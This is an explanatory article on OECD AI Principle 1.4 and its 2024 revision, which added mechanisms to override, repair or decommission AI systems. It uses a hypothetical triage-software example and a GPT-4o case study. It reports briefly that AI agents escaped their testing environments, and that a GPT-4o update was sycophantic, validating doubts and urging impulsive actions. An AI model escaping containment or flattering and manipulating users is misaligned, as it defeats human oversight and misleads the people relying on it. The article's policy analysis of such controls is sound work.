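# "Robustness, security and safety": OECD AI Principle 1.4 and its 2024 revision

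## What is OECD AI Principle 1.4, and what did it first say?

Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", is the safety provision of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding standard that 42 governments agreed to in May 2019. Its main point is that AI systems should work properly and without unreasonable risk, from design to retirement. A revision in May 2024 added ways to override, repair or decommission harmful systems and ways to protect the integrity of information. Two duties from the 2019 version, traceability and risk management, are now in Principle 1.5 on accountability.

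### The OECD and the force of a Recommendation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was founded in 1961. Its 38 member countries use it to compare policies and set common standards, and their governments act together through its Council. The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The notes to the current version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) call a Recommendation "a political commitment" and say the governments behind it should "do their best" to carry it out. The OECD's 2020 edition of the text used slightly stronger wording, saying that Recommendations had "great moral force" and that governments were to do "their utmost". It also said that members with no intention of complying usually abstain, so a government's support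 is some evidence that it intends to comply.

Governments that commit to promoting and implementing the principles are called Adherents, and they need not be OECD members. The Council also addressed the principles to "all AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. Principle 1.4 therefore applies to a software company in an Adherent country, but the company has not signed it, so any pressure to follow it has to come from the company's government or customers.

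The first half of the Recommendation sets out five principles for AI actors: inclusive growth and well-being (1.1), human-centred values and fairness (1.2), transparency and explainability (1.3), robustness, security and safety (1.4), and accountability (1.5). The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem, shape a helpful policy environment, prepare workers for a changing labour market and co-operate internationally. The heading of 1.4 has not changed since 2019. In *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, the French parliamentarian Karamanli (2026) listed it among the five principles in a draft resolution for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

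The first 42 Adherents were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the announcement reproduced in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents, according to the OECD's (2024) report to its Council on five years of implementation (the 2024 Report). They were the 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When ministers adopted the revision on 3 May 2024, the OECD (2024) gave the number as 47, "now including the EU".

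The current number of Adherents is less clear. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Together with the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48. The OECD's online overview of the principles still gave 47 in late November 2026, probably because the figure had not been updated since May 2024.

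### Eight months of drafting

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (now the Digital Policy Committee) agreed to set up an expert group to scope principles for trustworthy AI. More than 50 people joined, two of them from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) mentions representatives of 20 governments, as well as people from business, labour, civil society and academia. The OECD's list of participants also includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which are not OECD members. Of the two, only Singapore later became an Adherent.

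The group met four times. The first meeting was in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD. The group met again in Paris in November, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted it on 22 May.

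According to the OECD's summary, the expert group's own paper set out a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle. Principle 1.4 depends heavily on that framework, since a duty that applies in "each phase" means little unless the phases are defined. The OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019), a book chapter that built on the group's work, has as its fourth priority that AI systems be "robust and safe". The adopted heading also includes security, but this is probably just a difference in shorthand, because the chapter's summary includes secure systems too.

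### Clause (a): what counts as safe enough

The 2019 version of Principle 1.4 had three clauses. Clause (a) called for AI systems to be "robust, secure and safe" at every stage from design to retirement. They should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", and this applied to normal use, to "foreseeable use or misuse" and to "other adverse conditions".

The Recommendation defines "AI system" and "AI system lifecycle", but none of the other terms in the clause. The OECD's online commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, explains some of the others. It was online in April 2024, before the revision, so it explains the 2019 text, although it now accompanies the newer one. It describes robustness as the ability "to withstand or overcome adverse conditions", including digital security risks. Security and safety overlap with robustness and with each other.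 The OECD's example is a connected car or home appliance, where a digital security failure can become a physical danger.

Each condition in the list is broader than the one before. Normal use is what the makers intended. Foreseeable use or misuse covers what people will predictably do with a system, whether or not its makers approve, so a developer cannot avoid the duty simply by pointing to the instructions. "Other adverse conditions" is not limited by the word "foreseeable", so read literally it requires a system to cope even with trouble that nobody could have predicted. The drafters probably did not mean to go that far, and the word "unreasonable" at the end of the clause limits the duty.

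"Function appropriately" is looser. It most obviously means that a system does what its makers built it to do, to a standard its users can rely on. But a system can meet its specification and still be wrong for the place where it is installed, and the clause contains no test for whether it is.

The most important phrase in clause (a) is "unreasonable safety risk", because it implies that some safety risk is reasonable. When the Council adopted the text, the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, spoke of people trusting "that their safety and privacy will be paramount". Clause (a) is more modest, since a developer may accept a risk if it is small enough or if the cost of removing it is disproportionate. The OECD said that existing laws in areas such as consumer protection already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must determine, after consulting those affected, how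 far those laws apply to AI. Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom passed or amended laws on the use of self-driving cars, and in the 2024 Report the OECD counted these as laws against unreasonable safety risks under Principle 1.4.

Clause (a) describes what AI systems should be but doesn't name who is responsible for making them so. Responsible parties appear only in clauses (b) and (c) and in Principle 1.5, under which AI actors are accountable for the proper functioning of their systems.

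### Clause (b): traceability

Clause (b) began "To this end", tying it to the safety aim of clause (a). It said AI actors should "ensure traceability, including in relation to datasets, processes and decisions" over the lifecycle, so that someone could analyse a system's outcomes and answer questions about them. This effort should be "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art".

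The OECD distinguished traceability from explainability, the subject of Principle 1.3, by its focus on keeping records of where the data came from, how they were cleaned, and the metadata that describe them. Explainability means giving a person affected by a result an account of the factors and logic behind it. A system can have one without the other. The developer of a neural network may keep perfect records and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant why the network scored her as it did. Anyone can read a simple points-based formula, but if nobody noted which version was running last March, an investigator can't tell which one produced a decision made that month.

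The OECD's book chapter helps show why records matter more for machine learning than for older software. An auditor can read a rule-based program rule by rule. But some machine-learning systems change over time, and a particular prediction may appear only under certain conditions and with certain data. If an investigator cannot recreate these, the log may be the only evidence left.

The OECD added that traceability does not necessarily mean keeping the data themselves. This is a concession to privacy, but if the fault lies in a few corrupted entries, a description of the dataset may not be enough to find them. Clause (b) also left open whose questions deserve a response. A regulator's surely do, but it is unclear whether a patient's or a journalist's do.

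### Clause (c): risk management

Under clause (c), AI actors should continuously apply "a systematic risk management approach" to every phase of the lifecycle and address risks that include "privacy, digital security, safety and bias". The OECD describes four steps: identifying, assessing, prioritizing and reducing the risks. It acknowledged that protection costs money and that some risks call for a higher standard of prevention than others. It also advised AI actors to document their risk decisions at each phase, and referred them to its existing guidance on digital security and business due diligence.

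The duty applies to AI actors "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act". Some limit like this is necessary, because a clinic that rents a diagnostic tool cannot retrain it, and the tool's developer cannot observe what happens in the clinic. But the wording also gives each party grounds to say the other is responsible, and the 2019 text doesn't settle who must manage a risk that isn't clearly either party's. An organisation's own choices also affect its ability to act. If a hospital signs a contract that gives it no access to the system's logs, it becomes less able to manage the risks, and a literal reading of the principle would then reduce its duty.

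### A worked example: triage software

Suppose a hospital buys software for its emergency department. (The hospital and all the figures are invented.) The software uses a new patient's age and vital signs and the nurse's notes to recommend one of five levels of urgency. It fits the 2019 definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that make recommendations for "human-defined objectives". The developer, the hospital and the nurses who use the software are AI actors. The patients are "stakeholders", the Recommendation's wider term for everyone involved in or affected by AI systems.

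Under clause (a), normal use is ranking an adult with chest pain on an ordinary evening. A foreseeable use is a nurse trying the software on a child, though the developer trained it on adults. Foreseeable misuse might be staff exaggerating symptoms to move a patient up the queue, or accepting every recommendation unread because the waiting room is full. Adverse conditions would include a network failure, a bus crash that brings in forty people at once, or an intruder tampering with the scores. In all of these cases, the software should still rank patients sensibly, or at least fail in a way that staff notice.

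Following clauses (b) and (c) then creates a written record. The 2019 text divides the lifecycle into four phases, and the decision to retire a system can come at any point in the last one.

| Lifecycle phase (2019) | Record under clause (b) | Risk decision under clause (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data and models | Source and years of 200,000 past visits; which entries the developer removed, and why | The data include few children, so the developer restricts the software to adults |
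| Verification and validation | Model version, test data, and results by age, sex and language | The software rates 4% of urgent patients too low, but 9% of those who need an interpreter; the developer warns the hospital, which orders a second check by a nurse for that group |
| Deployment | Version installed, settings, who approved them, which staff had training | For two months the software runs beside the nurses' own ranking, and the nurses' ranking prevails |
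| Operation and monitoring | Every recommendation, with time and version, and whether a nurse changed it | A monthly review finds errors rising after the hospital replaced its monitors; it stops using the scores until the developer finds the cause |
| Retirement (a decision within operation) | Date, reason, and where the logs will stay | The developer ends security updates, so the hospital returns to its paper protocol |

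Now a patient who speaks little of the local language waits three hours with sepsis, and the family asks why. The log shows that the software put her at level four and that no nurse changed it. The test results show that the developer knew of the software's weakness with such patients, and the risk file shows that the hospital had ordered a second check. An investigator can then ask whether anyone carried out that check. But these records don't show why the software gave her temperature so little weight, which is a matter of explainability.

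The qualifiers in clause (c) divide the work fairly naturally here. Only the developer could have retrained the model, and only the hospital could have scheduled a nurse for the second check. The nurse on duty, alone at four in the morning, had the least ability to act of the three, though she was the last person who could have caught the mistake.

### Why the text has no numbers

The 2019 text gives no way to decide whether 9% was an unreasonable risk, because it sets no maximum error rate and no test that a system must pass. It also does not specify how long an AI actor should keep records, or how often "continuous" risk management requires a check. A hospital whose software misses 9% of urgent patients and one whose software misses 2% could both claim to follow Principle 1.4. The phrase "state of art" does provide something of a standard, but it changes as the technology changes.

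This was deliberate, because the OECD wanted a standard that was "flexible enough to stand the test of time in a rapidly evolving field". It also meant the Recommendation to complement its existing standards on privacy, digital security and business conduct. The argument for flexibility has force, since a single error rate could hardly have suited triage software, self-driving cars and film recommendations in 2019, let alone later systems. The conditions listed in clause (a) remain word for word in the current version. But this kind of durability is easy to achieve, because a text without thresholds has few details to go out of date.

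The drafters left it to others to work out the measurements. Elsewhere, the 2019 Recommendation says governments should promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, and the Council told its committee to develop practical guidance and report on progress by the end of 2019. Governments should also encourage internationally comparable metrics, but those named in the Recommendation concern AI research, development and deployment, so they would count activity rather than failures. A binding limit on emergencies missed by the triage software would therefore have to come from national law, most likely the rules on medical devices, and only if the hospital's government had decided that those rules cover such software.

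## What did the May 2024 revision change, and why?

The revision of 3 May 2024 left the opening standard of Principle 1.4 almost unchanged and replaced everything below it. Traceability and risk management moved to Principle 1.5. Two new clauses took their place: an override clause, for stopping or fixing systems that go wrong, and an information-integrity clause, which responds mainly to AI-generated falsehoods. The OECD explained each of these changes in about a paragraph in the 2024 Report, dated nine days earlier.

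The 2019 wording below comes from the OECD's 2020 edition of the text, and the 2024 wording from the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 2019 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic standard | 1.4(a): no "unreasonable safety risk" | 1.4(a): no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
| Traceability | 1.4(b): records for analysing a system's "outcomes" | 1.5(b): records for analysing its "outputs" |
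| Risk management | 1.4(c): risks include "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" | 1.5(c): adds responsible business conduct, co-operation with suppliers and users, and labour and intellectual property rights; "bias" becomes "harmful bias" |
| Override, repair, decommissioning | No provision | 1.4(b) |
| Information integrity | No provision | 1.4(c) |

A reference to "Principle 1.4(b)" is ambiguous without a year, because it means traceability in the 2019 version and the override clause in the 2024 version.

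### Security risks in clause (a)

The 2019 version of clause (a) required systems to be secure as well as safe, but it ended by ruling out only unreasonable safety risks. Triage software that ranked every patient correctly but leaked their records would not have been secure, yet it arguably would not have posed an unreasonable safety risk. The 2024 version adds security risks to the ending, and "and/or" means that either kind of risk is enough to breach the clause. The OECD gave no separate reason for this change in the 2024 Report, and it was probably just meant to make the wording consistent.

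The French text, which is equally official, differs on another point. The English covers "foreseeable use or misuse", where "foreseeable" most naturally describes both. In the OECD's *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), "prévisibles" describes only use, so the text also covers misuse ("utilisation abusive") that a developer could not have foreseen.

### Why traceability and risk management moved

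According to the OECD's 2024 Report, work on accountability since 2019 had made it clear that traceability and risk management apply to all the values-based principles and to every phase of the lifecycle, and therefore belonged under accountability. This is a good argument, but it also applied in 2019, because the original risk clause already listed privacy and bias, which fall mainly under Principle 1.2. Similarly, the log that lets an investigator reconstruct a triage decision is just as useful to a patient who suspects discrimination.

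The move also changed the purpose of the records, from supporting the safety standard in clause (a) in the 2019 version to supporting the accountability of AI actors in the 2024 version. That accountability extends to "the respect of the above principles", so it covers fairness and transparency as well as safety.

The switch from "outcomes" to "outputs" is smaller but could matter. In the hospital example, the software's output was a score of four, and the outcome was a woman with sepsis waiting three hours. Read strictly, the 2024 version requires records good enough to analyse the score, but not necessarily the wait that followed. The drafters probably only wanted to match the definition of an AI system, which has referred to "outputs" since the Council revised it in November 2023. The traceability clause still covers "responses to inquiry", so the family could ask about the wait.

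The revision also expanded the risk management provision when moving it. AI actors should now also adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for companies finding and dealing with the harm they cause or contribute to, including through their business relationships. Where appropriate, they should do this together with suppliers, users and others. The OECD had in mind hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. This partly fixes a weakness of the 2019 version, under which the developer and the hospital could each say that a risk was the other's to manage. They should now at least discuss it with each other, but the text still doesn't settle which of them has to act if they disagree.

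The revised definition of the lifecycle slightly extends the duty to manage risk, because it lists "retire/decommission" as a separate phase and risk management applies to each phase. The OECD considered the new definition substantively the same as the old one, but it is now harder to argue that a hospital can switch off its triage software without first considering what will replace it.

The narrowing of "bias" to "harmful bias" was more contentious. The OECD wanted to single out bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, criticised the revision for weakening the language on algorithmic bias and, in Principle 1.3, on the right to contest adverse decisions, according to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot work as intended. The OECD's distinction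 is reasonable, since statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error, including harmless ones. But developers often can't tell whether a bias is harmful until they investigate it, and the new wording makes it easier for them to decide in advance that there is nothing to investigate.

The revision made Principle 1.4 less complete when read alone. The 2024 version contains a general standard and some remedies for when things go wrong, but no routine work in between. The Recommendation says that its principles "should be considered as a whole", which is a reasonable rule of interpretation but doesn't help a reader who looks up only the principle with "safety" in its name.

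### Loss of control as a reason for the override clause

The OECD proposed the override clause "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It called this a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and at the summits then planned in Korea and France.

So the clause came more from diplomatic discussion than from five years' experience with the principle. To show that governments were carrying out the 2019 version, the OECD cited measures such as Canada's mandatory impact assessments for automated decisions in federal institutions, a planned national data inventory in Türkiye, and the laws on self-driving cars. It presented none of them as a way to stop a system that misbehaves. This doesn't make the clause a bad idea, but the OECD recommended it with little evidence of how such a duty would work.

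The OECD's public explanations of the revision had a different emphasis. Its press release, OECD (2024), listed the override clause first among the changes, under "safety concerns", but did not mention loss of control. *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's policy site, went further. According to the post, the principles deal with tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD handles in other ways, such as horizon scanning. The post carries a disclaimer that it represents only its authors' views, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 Report, because humans losing control of AI was surely one of the more hypothetical risks on governments' agendas in 2024.

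A government could support the clause without believing that AI agents might evade their operators, because "undesired behaviour" also covers a chatbot that insults customers. The danger of evasion has since become less hypothetical. In December 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé wrote in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had recently escaped their testing environments.

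### A close reading of the override clause

The clause applies when a system risks "causing undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". Under the first condition, harm need not have occurred yet, though "undue", like "unreasonable" in clause (a), implies that some harm is acceptable. The second condition doesn't require any harm, and the clause doesn't specify whose desires count. For example, a hospital may want software that sends patients home quickly even if the patients don't. The original definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives", which might have provided a standard, but the Council dropped that phrase in November 2023.

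In either situation, it should be possible to override, repair or decommission the system. The clause concerns the ability to intervene and contains no duty to do so. A hospital that can switch off dangerous software but leaves it running has satisfied the override clause, although it has probably breached clause (a).

The 2024 Report described a need for mechanisms by which people could override, repair or decommission such systems "as needed". The adopted clause says that mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate", and it adds the word "safely". The report did not set out a full draft, so these differences do not prove late bargaining. "Safely" makes the clause more demanding, because abruptly shutting down a system that people depend on can itself hurt them. "As appropriate" makes it less demanding, because someone may conclude that a system needs no such mechanism, which is sensible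 for a spam filter. But the clause includes no test of what is appropriate, and the person deciding will often be the one who would have to pay for the mechanism.

It is also unclear whether a human has to do the overriding. In the background note to the current text, the OECD describes the aim as allowing people to override, repair or decommission systems safely "by human interaction". Those words are not in the clause itself, and the OECD warns that additional material in the document does not necessarily reflect its members' official views. An automatic cut-off, even one controlled by another AI system, would satisfy the adopted wording. Principle 1.2(b) partly fills this gap by calling for safeguards such as "capacity for human agency and oversight", but this is a general safeguard and does not specifically require that a person be able to stop the system.

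The French text, which also doesn't mention human interaction, uses "neutralisés" for "overridden". In English, a nurse overrides the triage software if she moves one patient up the queue, even if the software keeps running. "Neutraliser" suggests disabling the whole system. A hospital where nurses could correct individual scores but nobody could turn the scoring off could more easily argue that it meets the principle under the English version.

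### Who has to provide the mechanisms?

In the 2019 version, the two duties that have since moved both began with "AI actors should". The override clause says only that mechanisms "should be in place", not who should provide them. Two other parts of the Recommendation might assign that duty to AI actors. Principle 1.5(a) makes AI actors accountable for respecting "the above principles", which include 1.4, and a general call before the principles urges "all AI actors" to implement them "according to their respective roles".

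Suppose the triage software starts ranking patients with chest pain too low. The nurses can ignore the scores, but only the developer can repair the model. The hospital finds that it can't disconnect the software without losing access to its patient records. Under Principle 1.5(a), the developer and the hospital are both accountable "based on their roles", but they will disagree about who should have provided a separate off switch. The developer will say that the hospital should have asked for one when it signed the contract, while the hospital will argue that any competent developer would have built one.

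The other provisions therefore fill only part of the gap. They establish that the override clause applies to somebody, but they don't divide the work among AI actors. They may also miss some companies that could stop a system, such as those that rent out computing power. Principle 1.5(c) lists suppliers of "AI resources" separately from AI actors, which suggests that such a company is not automatically an AI actor. If it isn't, neither Principle 1.5(a) nor the general call applies to it.

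The OECD's later *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) helps a little by suggesting that companies involved in the AI lifecycle establish mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This identifies who should act, and "intended use" is easier to check than "undesired behaviour". But the guidance is voluntary, and the suggestion is one of many practical examples that the OECD says will not suit every situation. It also groups developers with deployers, so it may not settle the dispute between the developer and the hospital.

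### Information integrity

Under the information-integrity clause, mechanisms should, where technically feasible, "bolster information integrity while ensuring respect for freedom of expression". The Recommendation does not define information integrity, but the OECD's 2024 Report connected it with people's access to "accurate, evidence-based, and plural information sources". The worry was that generative AI makes it easy to produce convincing synthetic content, and that the resulting misinformation and disinformation could harm democratic processes.

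In practice, the clause points mainly to ways of showing where content came from, such as visible labels and hidden watermarks. The OECD's 2026 guidance recommends such tools to companies, again "where technically feasible". The limit is necessary, it explains, because detecting the origin of digital content is "extremely difficult at internet scale and speed", as manipulation software keeps improving and anyone can alter a file's metadata.

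"Technically feasible" is in one respect stricter than the override clause's "as appropriate", because it excuses a company that cannot label its images but not one that finds labelling expensive or bad for business. The verb "bolster" offsets much of this strictness, since almost any improvement would count. Even a perfect label only identifies a source, so an accurate AI-drawn chart would carry a warning while a genuine photograph with a false caption would not.

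The reference to freedom of expression also favours labels over filters. To filter out false statements, someone has to decide what is false, and the filter will sometimes block lawful speech, whereas a label lets readers see the content and judge it. The OECD treated information integrity and freedom of expression as mutually supportive, on the grounds that freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information. The two can still conflict, for instance when a watermark helps a government trace an anonymous critic.

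The information-integrity clause would have fitted better in Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, where the same revision added "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". There is a case for treating it as a safety matter, since false content can do real damage and clause (a) of Principle 1.4 already covers foreseeable misuse. But an image generator that produces a flawless fake on request is working as its makers intended. It may be robust and secure, and the person using it is in no danger. The harm falls on the public, through what other people come to believe. Putting the clause in 1.4 therefore stretches "safety" to include the health of public debate, and the OECD never really explained why it addressed the same concern in both principles.

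### What the move did to the statistics

Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, had sorted 74 kinds of regulatory requirement under the OECD principles to compare national AI rules. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, re-sorted them to fit the new text. They moved requirements on assessing, disclosing, managing, monitoring and notifying risks to Principle 1.5, and matched data security and incident notification to Principle 1.4. The share of requirements under 1.4 fell by 7 percent, and the share under 1.5 rose by 8 percent, to 32 percent. Canada had the largest fall under 1.4, at 19 percent, and Canada and the United States had the largest rises under 1.5, at 16 percent each.

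Giardini and Fritz don't specify whether these changes are in percentage points. They probably are, because the fall and the rise nearly cancel out, as changes in shares of a fixed total should. In that case, accountability rose from 24 to 32 percent of the total. If the rise was relative, it started from about 30 percent. Either way, no government had changed a law. Anyone who compares how much countries regulate "robustness, security and safety" before and after May 2024 should therefore check which version of the principles the figures use. Otherwise, Canada will appear to have suddenly started regulating safety less.

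The same analysis is less reliable on wording. Giardini and Fritz say that the Council generally replaced "output" with "outcome", but it did the opposite. They also reverse a change in Principle 1.3. Plain and easy-to-understand information was originally meant to help people challenge a result, and is now meant to help them understand it.

In June 2026, two years after the revision, the OECD's page on Principle 1.4 displayed the new clauses, but the rationale beneath them still named traceability and risk management as the "two ways to maintain robust, safe and secure AI systems". It did not mention the additions on overriding a system and on information integrity. A company that relied on the rationale would carry out the 2019 version of the principle.

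### The next review

Under the 2024 version, the Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on the Recommendation's implementation and continued relevance within five years of the revision, by 3 May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. The following report could therefore come as late as 2039. The Council can change the text without waiting for a report. It revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023, almost six months before it received its first report on the Recommendation.

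## What does it take to override, repair or decommission an AI system?

The override clause of the 2024 version lists three actions without defining them. In ordinary usage, overriding an AI system means stopping it or replacing its output while it runs. Repairing it means changing it or restoring an earlier version that worked. Decommissioning it means withdrawing it permanently without harming the people who depend on it. All three require preparation, because a hospital that discovers a fault at night can use only the controls it has already set up.

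### What has to exist beforehand

Whoever intervenes needs the authority to do so, a trigger that tells them when, technical access to the system, and a fallback that they have tested. For the triage software in the earlier example, a hospital might arrange these as follows:

| | Override | Repair | Decommissioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The nurse on duty | The developer, with the hospital's consent | The hospital's management |
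| Trigger | A score that doesn't fit the patient | A monthly review finds more missed emergencies than the agreed limit | A repair fails, or the developer ends security updates |
| Technical access | A control that changes one score or turns off all of them | The model, its settings and stored copies of earlier versions | A way to disconnect the software without losing patient records |
| Tested fallback | The nurses' own ranking | The last version that passed its tests | A paper protocol, and staff who have practised it |

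A nurse can't wait for a committee before she moves a patient up the queue, so she needs the authority to override the AI system herself. Decommissioning the system affects the whole department, and there is usually time for a committee to decide.

Who can change an AI system depends on where the software runs. If a hospital uses a system that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can repair it overnight for every customer, but can also change it without the hospital noticing. If the system runs on the hospital's own machines, the hospital can keep an old version, but a fix has no effect until someone installs it.

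The fallback is probably the part most likely to become unreliable over time. After three years of following the software, some nurses will never have ranked a full waiting room themselves. The hospital can check whether nurses can do this by turning off the scores for an hour each month. Old versions of the software can also become unusable, for instance if they can't read data from monitors that the hospital bought later.

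### Official wording before 2024

Public bodies had asked for much of this before the OECD did. The EU published an expert group's ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to the think tank cep. The OECD Council adopted its original Recommendation six weeks later, without such a provision. The guidelines, as summarised by Informa Connect, say AI systems should have "a fallback plan in case of problems", such as switching from a statistical method to fixed rules or asking a human operator before continuing. This kind of override is started by the system itself, so it works only if the system can detect the problem. Triage software can flag a missing blood pressure reading, but it is much less likely to flag that it gives patients who need an interpreter too low a priority, since nothing in their data looks wrong.

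In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted a principle called "governable", under which it promised to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020, set nine principles for AI in federal work outside defence and intelligence, according to LegisTrack's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). One called for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications whose performance or outcomes were inconsistent with their intended use.

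The US standards agency, NIST, repeated those three verbs in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It also said that organisations should assign responsibility for using the mechanisms, and it covered the safe phasing out of systems separately. The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies uses nearly the same wording on both points, so the practical advice behind the override clause comes largely from the United States.

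The American texts set a clearer test than the OECD's "undesired behaviour" because they refer to what was intended. But the OECD clause has the advantage of including repair. The two American provisions of 2020 provide only for replacing a misbehaving system or switching it off, and most faults don't justify losing a system that people rely on.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the 2024 international technical specification on controllability, covers the engineering. It treats control as something that passes between an AI system and whoever takes over. Designers should make the system's current state observable and provide ways to change it. They should also plan for the time and cost of the handover, prepare for uncertainty during it, and test that it all works. In the hospital, the handover is the few minutes in which nurses reassess thirty patients whom the software has already ranked. If switching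 the software off leaves them with an unsorted list of names, the handover has failed even though the off switch worked. The specification allows the controller to be a human or another external agent, so it doesn't settle whether a person must do the overriding.

### The OECD's guidance for companies

The OECD's most detailed advice is in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two OECD committees approved on 26 January 2026. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, dates the guidance's publication to 19 February. Under its six steps, companies should build responsible conduct into their policies and management, identify and assess harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate what they have done, and help remedy damage.

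Much of the preparation belongs in the first step. The OECD suggests that companies set limits on the risk they will tolerate, write contingency plans for failures, and develop processes for phasing out systems safely. These suggestions also apply to companies that only use AI. The hospital should therefore have its own plan for withdrawing the triage software, whatever the developer has promised.

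The third step, on stopping and reducing harm, includes a response plan that a company draws up before deployment. The plan lists the situations that call for a correction, the signs that would reveal them, the members of the response team and the decisions each member can make. It also specifies how far decisions are automatic and how far the protocol is binding. If the protocol is only advisory, a sales director can overrule an engineer who wants to suspend a profitable system.

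The override clause concerns only the ability to intervene, but the guidance also covers when a company should stop. Where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important to cease development and deployment "in a responsible manner" until the company can manage the risks. The OECD then wants extensive testing, ideally with outsiders involved, and "a high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing harm. If no fix is robust enough, the company should consider alternatives such as decommissioning.

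The OECD suggests a roadmap for ending the use of systems that are hard to stop because of a long contract or a public service that depends on them, and perhaps a public explanation of the delay. A developer that has already sold a system can still put pressure on the buyer by restricting updates, customer support or access to servers. These restrictions can also cause harm, since patients, for example, may be safer with an updated system than with a neglected one.

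OECD Watch, which had worked with civil society groups and unions for a stronger text, considered the guidance useful but was disappointed that it did not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The complaint matters for the override clause because a company can't set a trigger for a risk it hasn't thought of.

Reports from other users can partly fill that gap. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), which the guidance cites in its passage on suspending systems, offers a shared format with 29 criteria. A hospital that sees two missed emergencies in a year may attribute them to chance. If twenty hospitals each report two, and identify the same product and version, the developer has forty cases that show a pattern. The OECD also distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. Reports of both are relevant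 because the override clause applies as soon as a system risks undue harm. Someone still has to decide in advance how many reports, and how serious, will lead to a suspension.

### GPT-4o: two repairs and a disputed retirement

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT, shows how the actions differ in practice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took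 about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The new system prompt and the rollback were both repairs. The prompt was nearly as quick as an override, but it changed how the model behaved from then on rather than stopping or replacing a particular answer. The rollback withdrew one update and left GPT-4o in service, so it was not a decommissioning.

OpenAI had the authority, the access and a working fallback, but its way of recognising when to intervene was weak. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking launches based on such judgements, even when the measurements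 look good.

Retiring the model was harder. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to VentureBeat. Consumer accounts lost GPT-4o when they received the new model, with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and by 12 August OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

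OpenAI reversed its decommissioning of GPT-4o within a week. Old conversations opened in GPT-5 as a fallback, but many users didn't accept it as one. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The second attempt came in stages. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and fifteen days falls well short of "plenty of notice". Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this was a lot of people. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and existing conversations moved to newer models.

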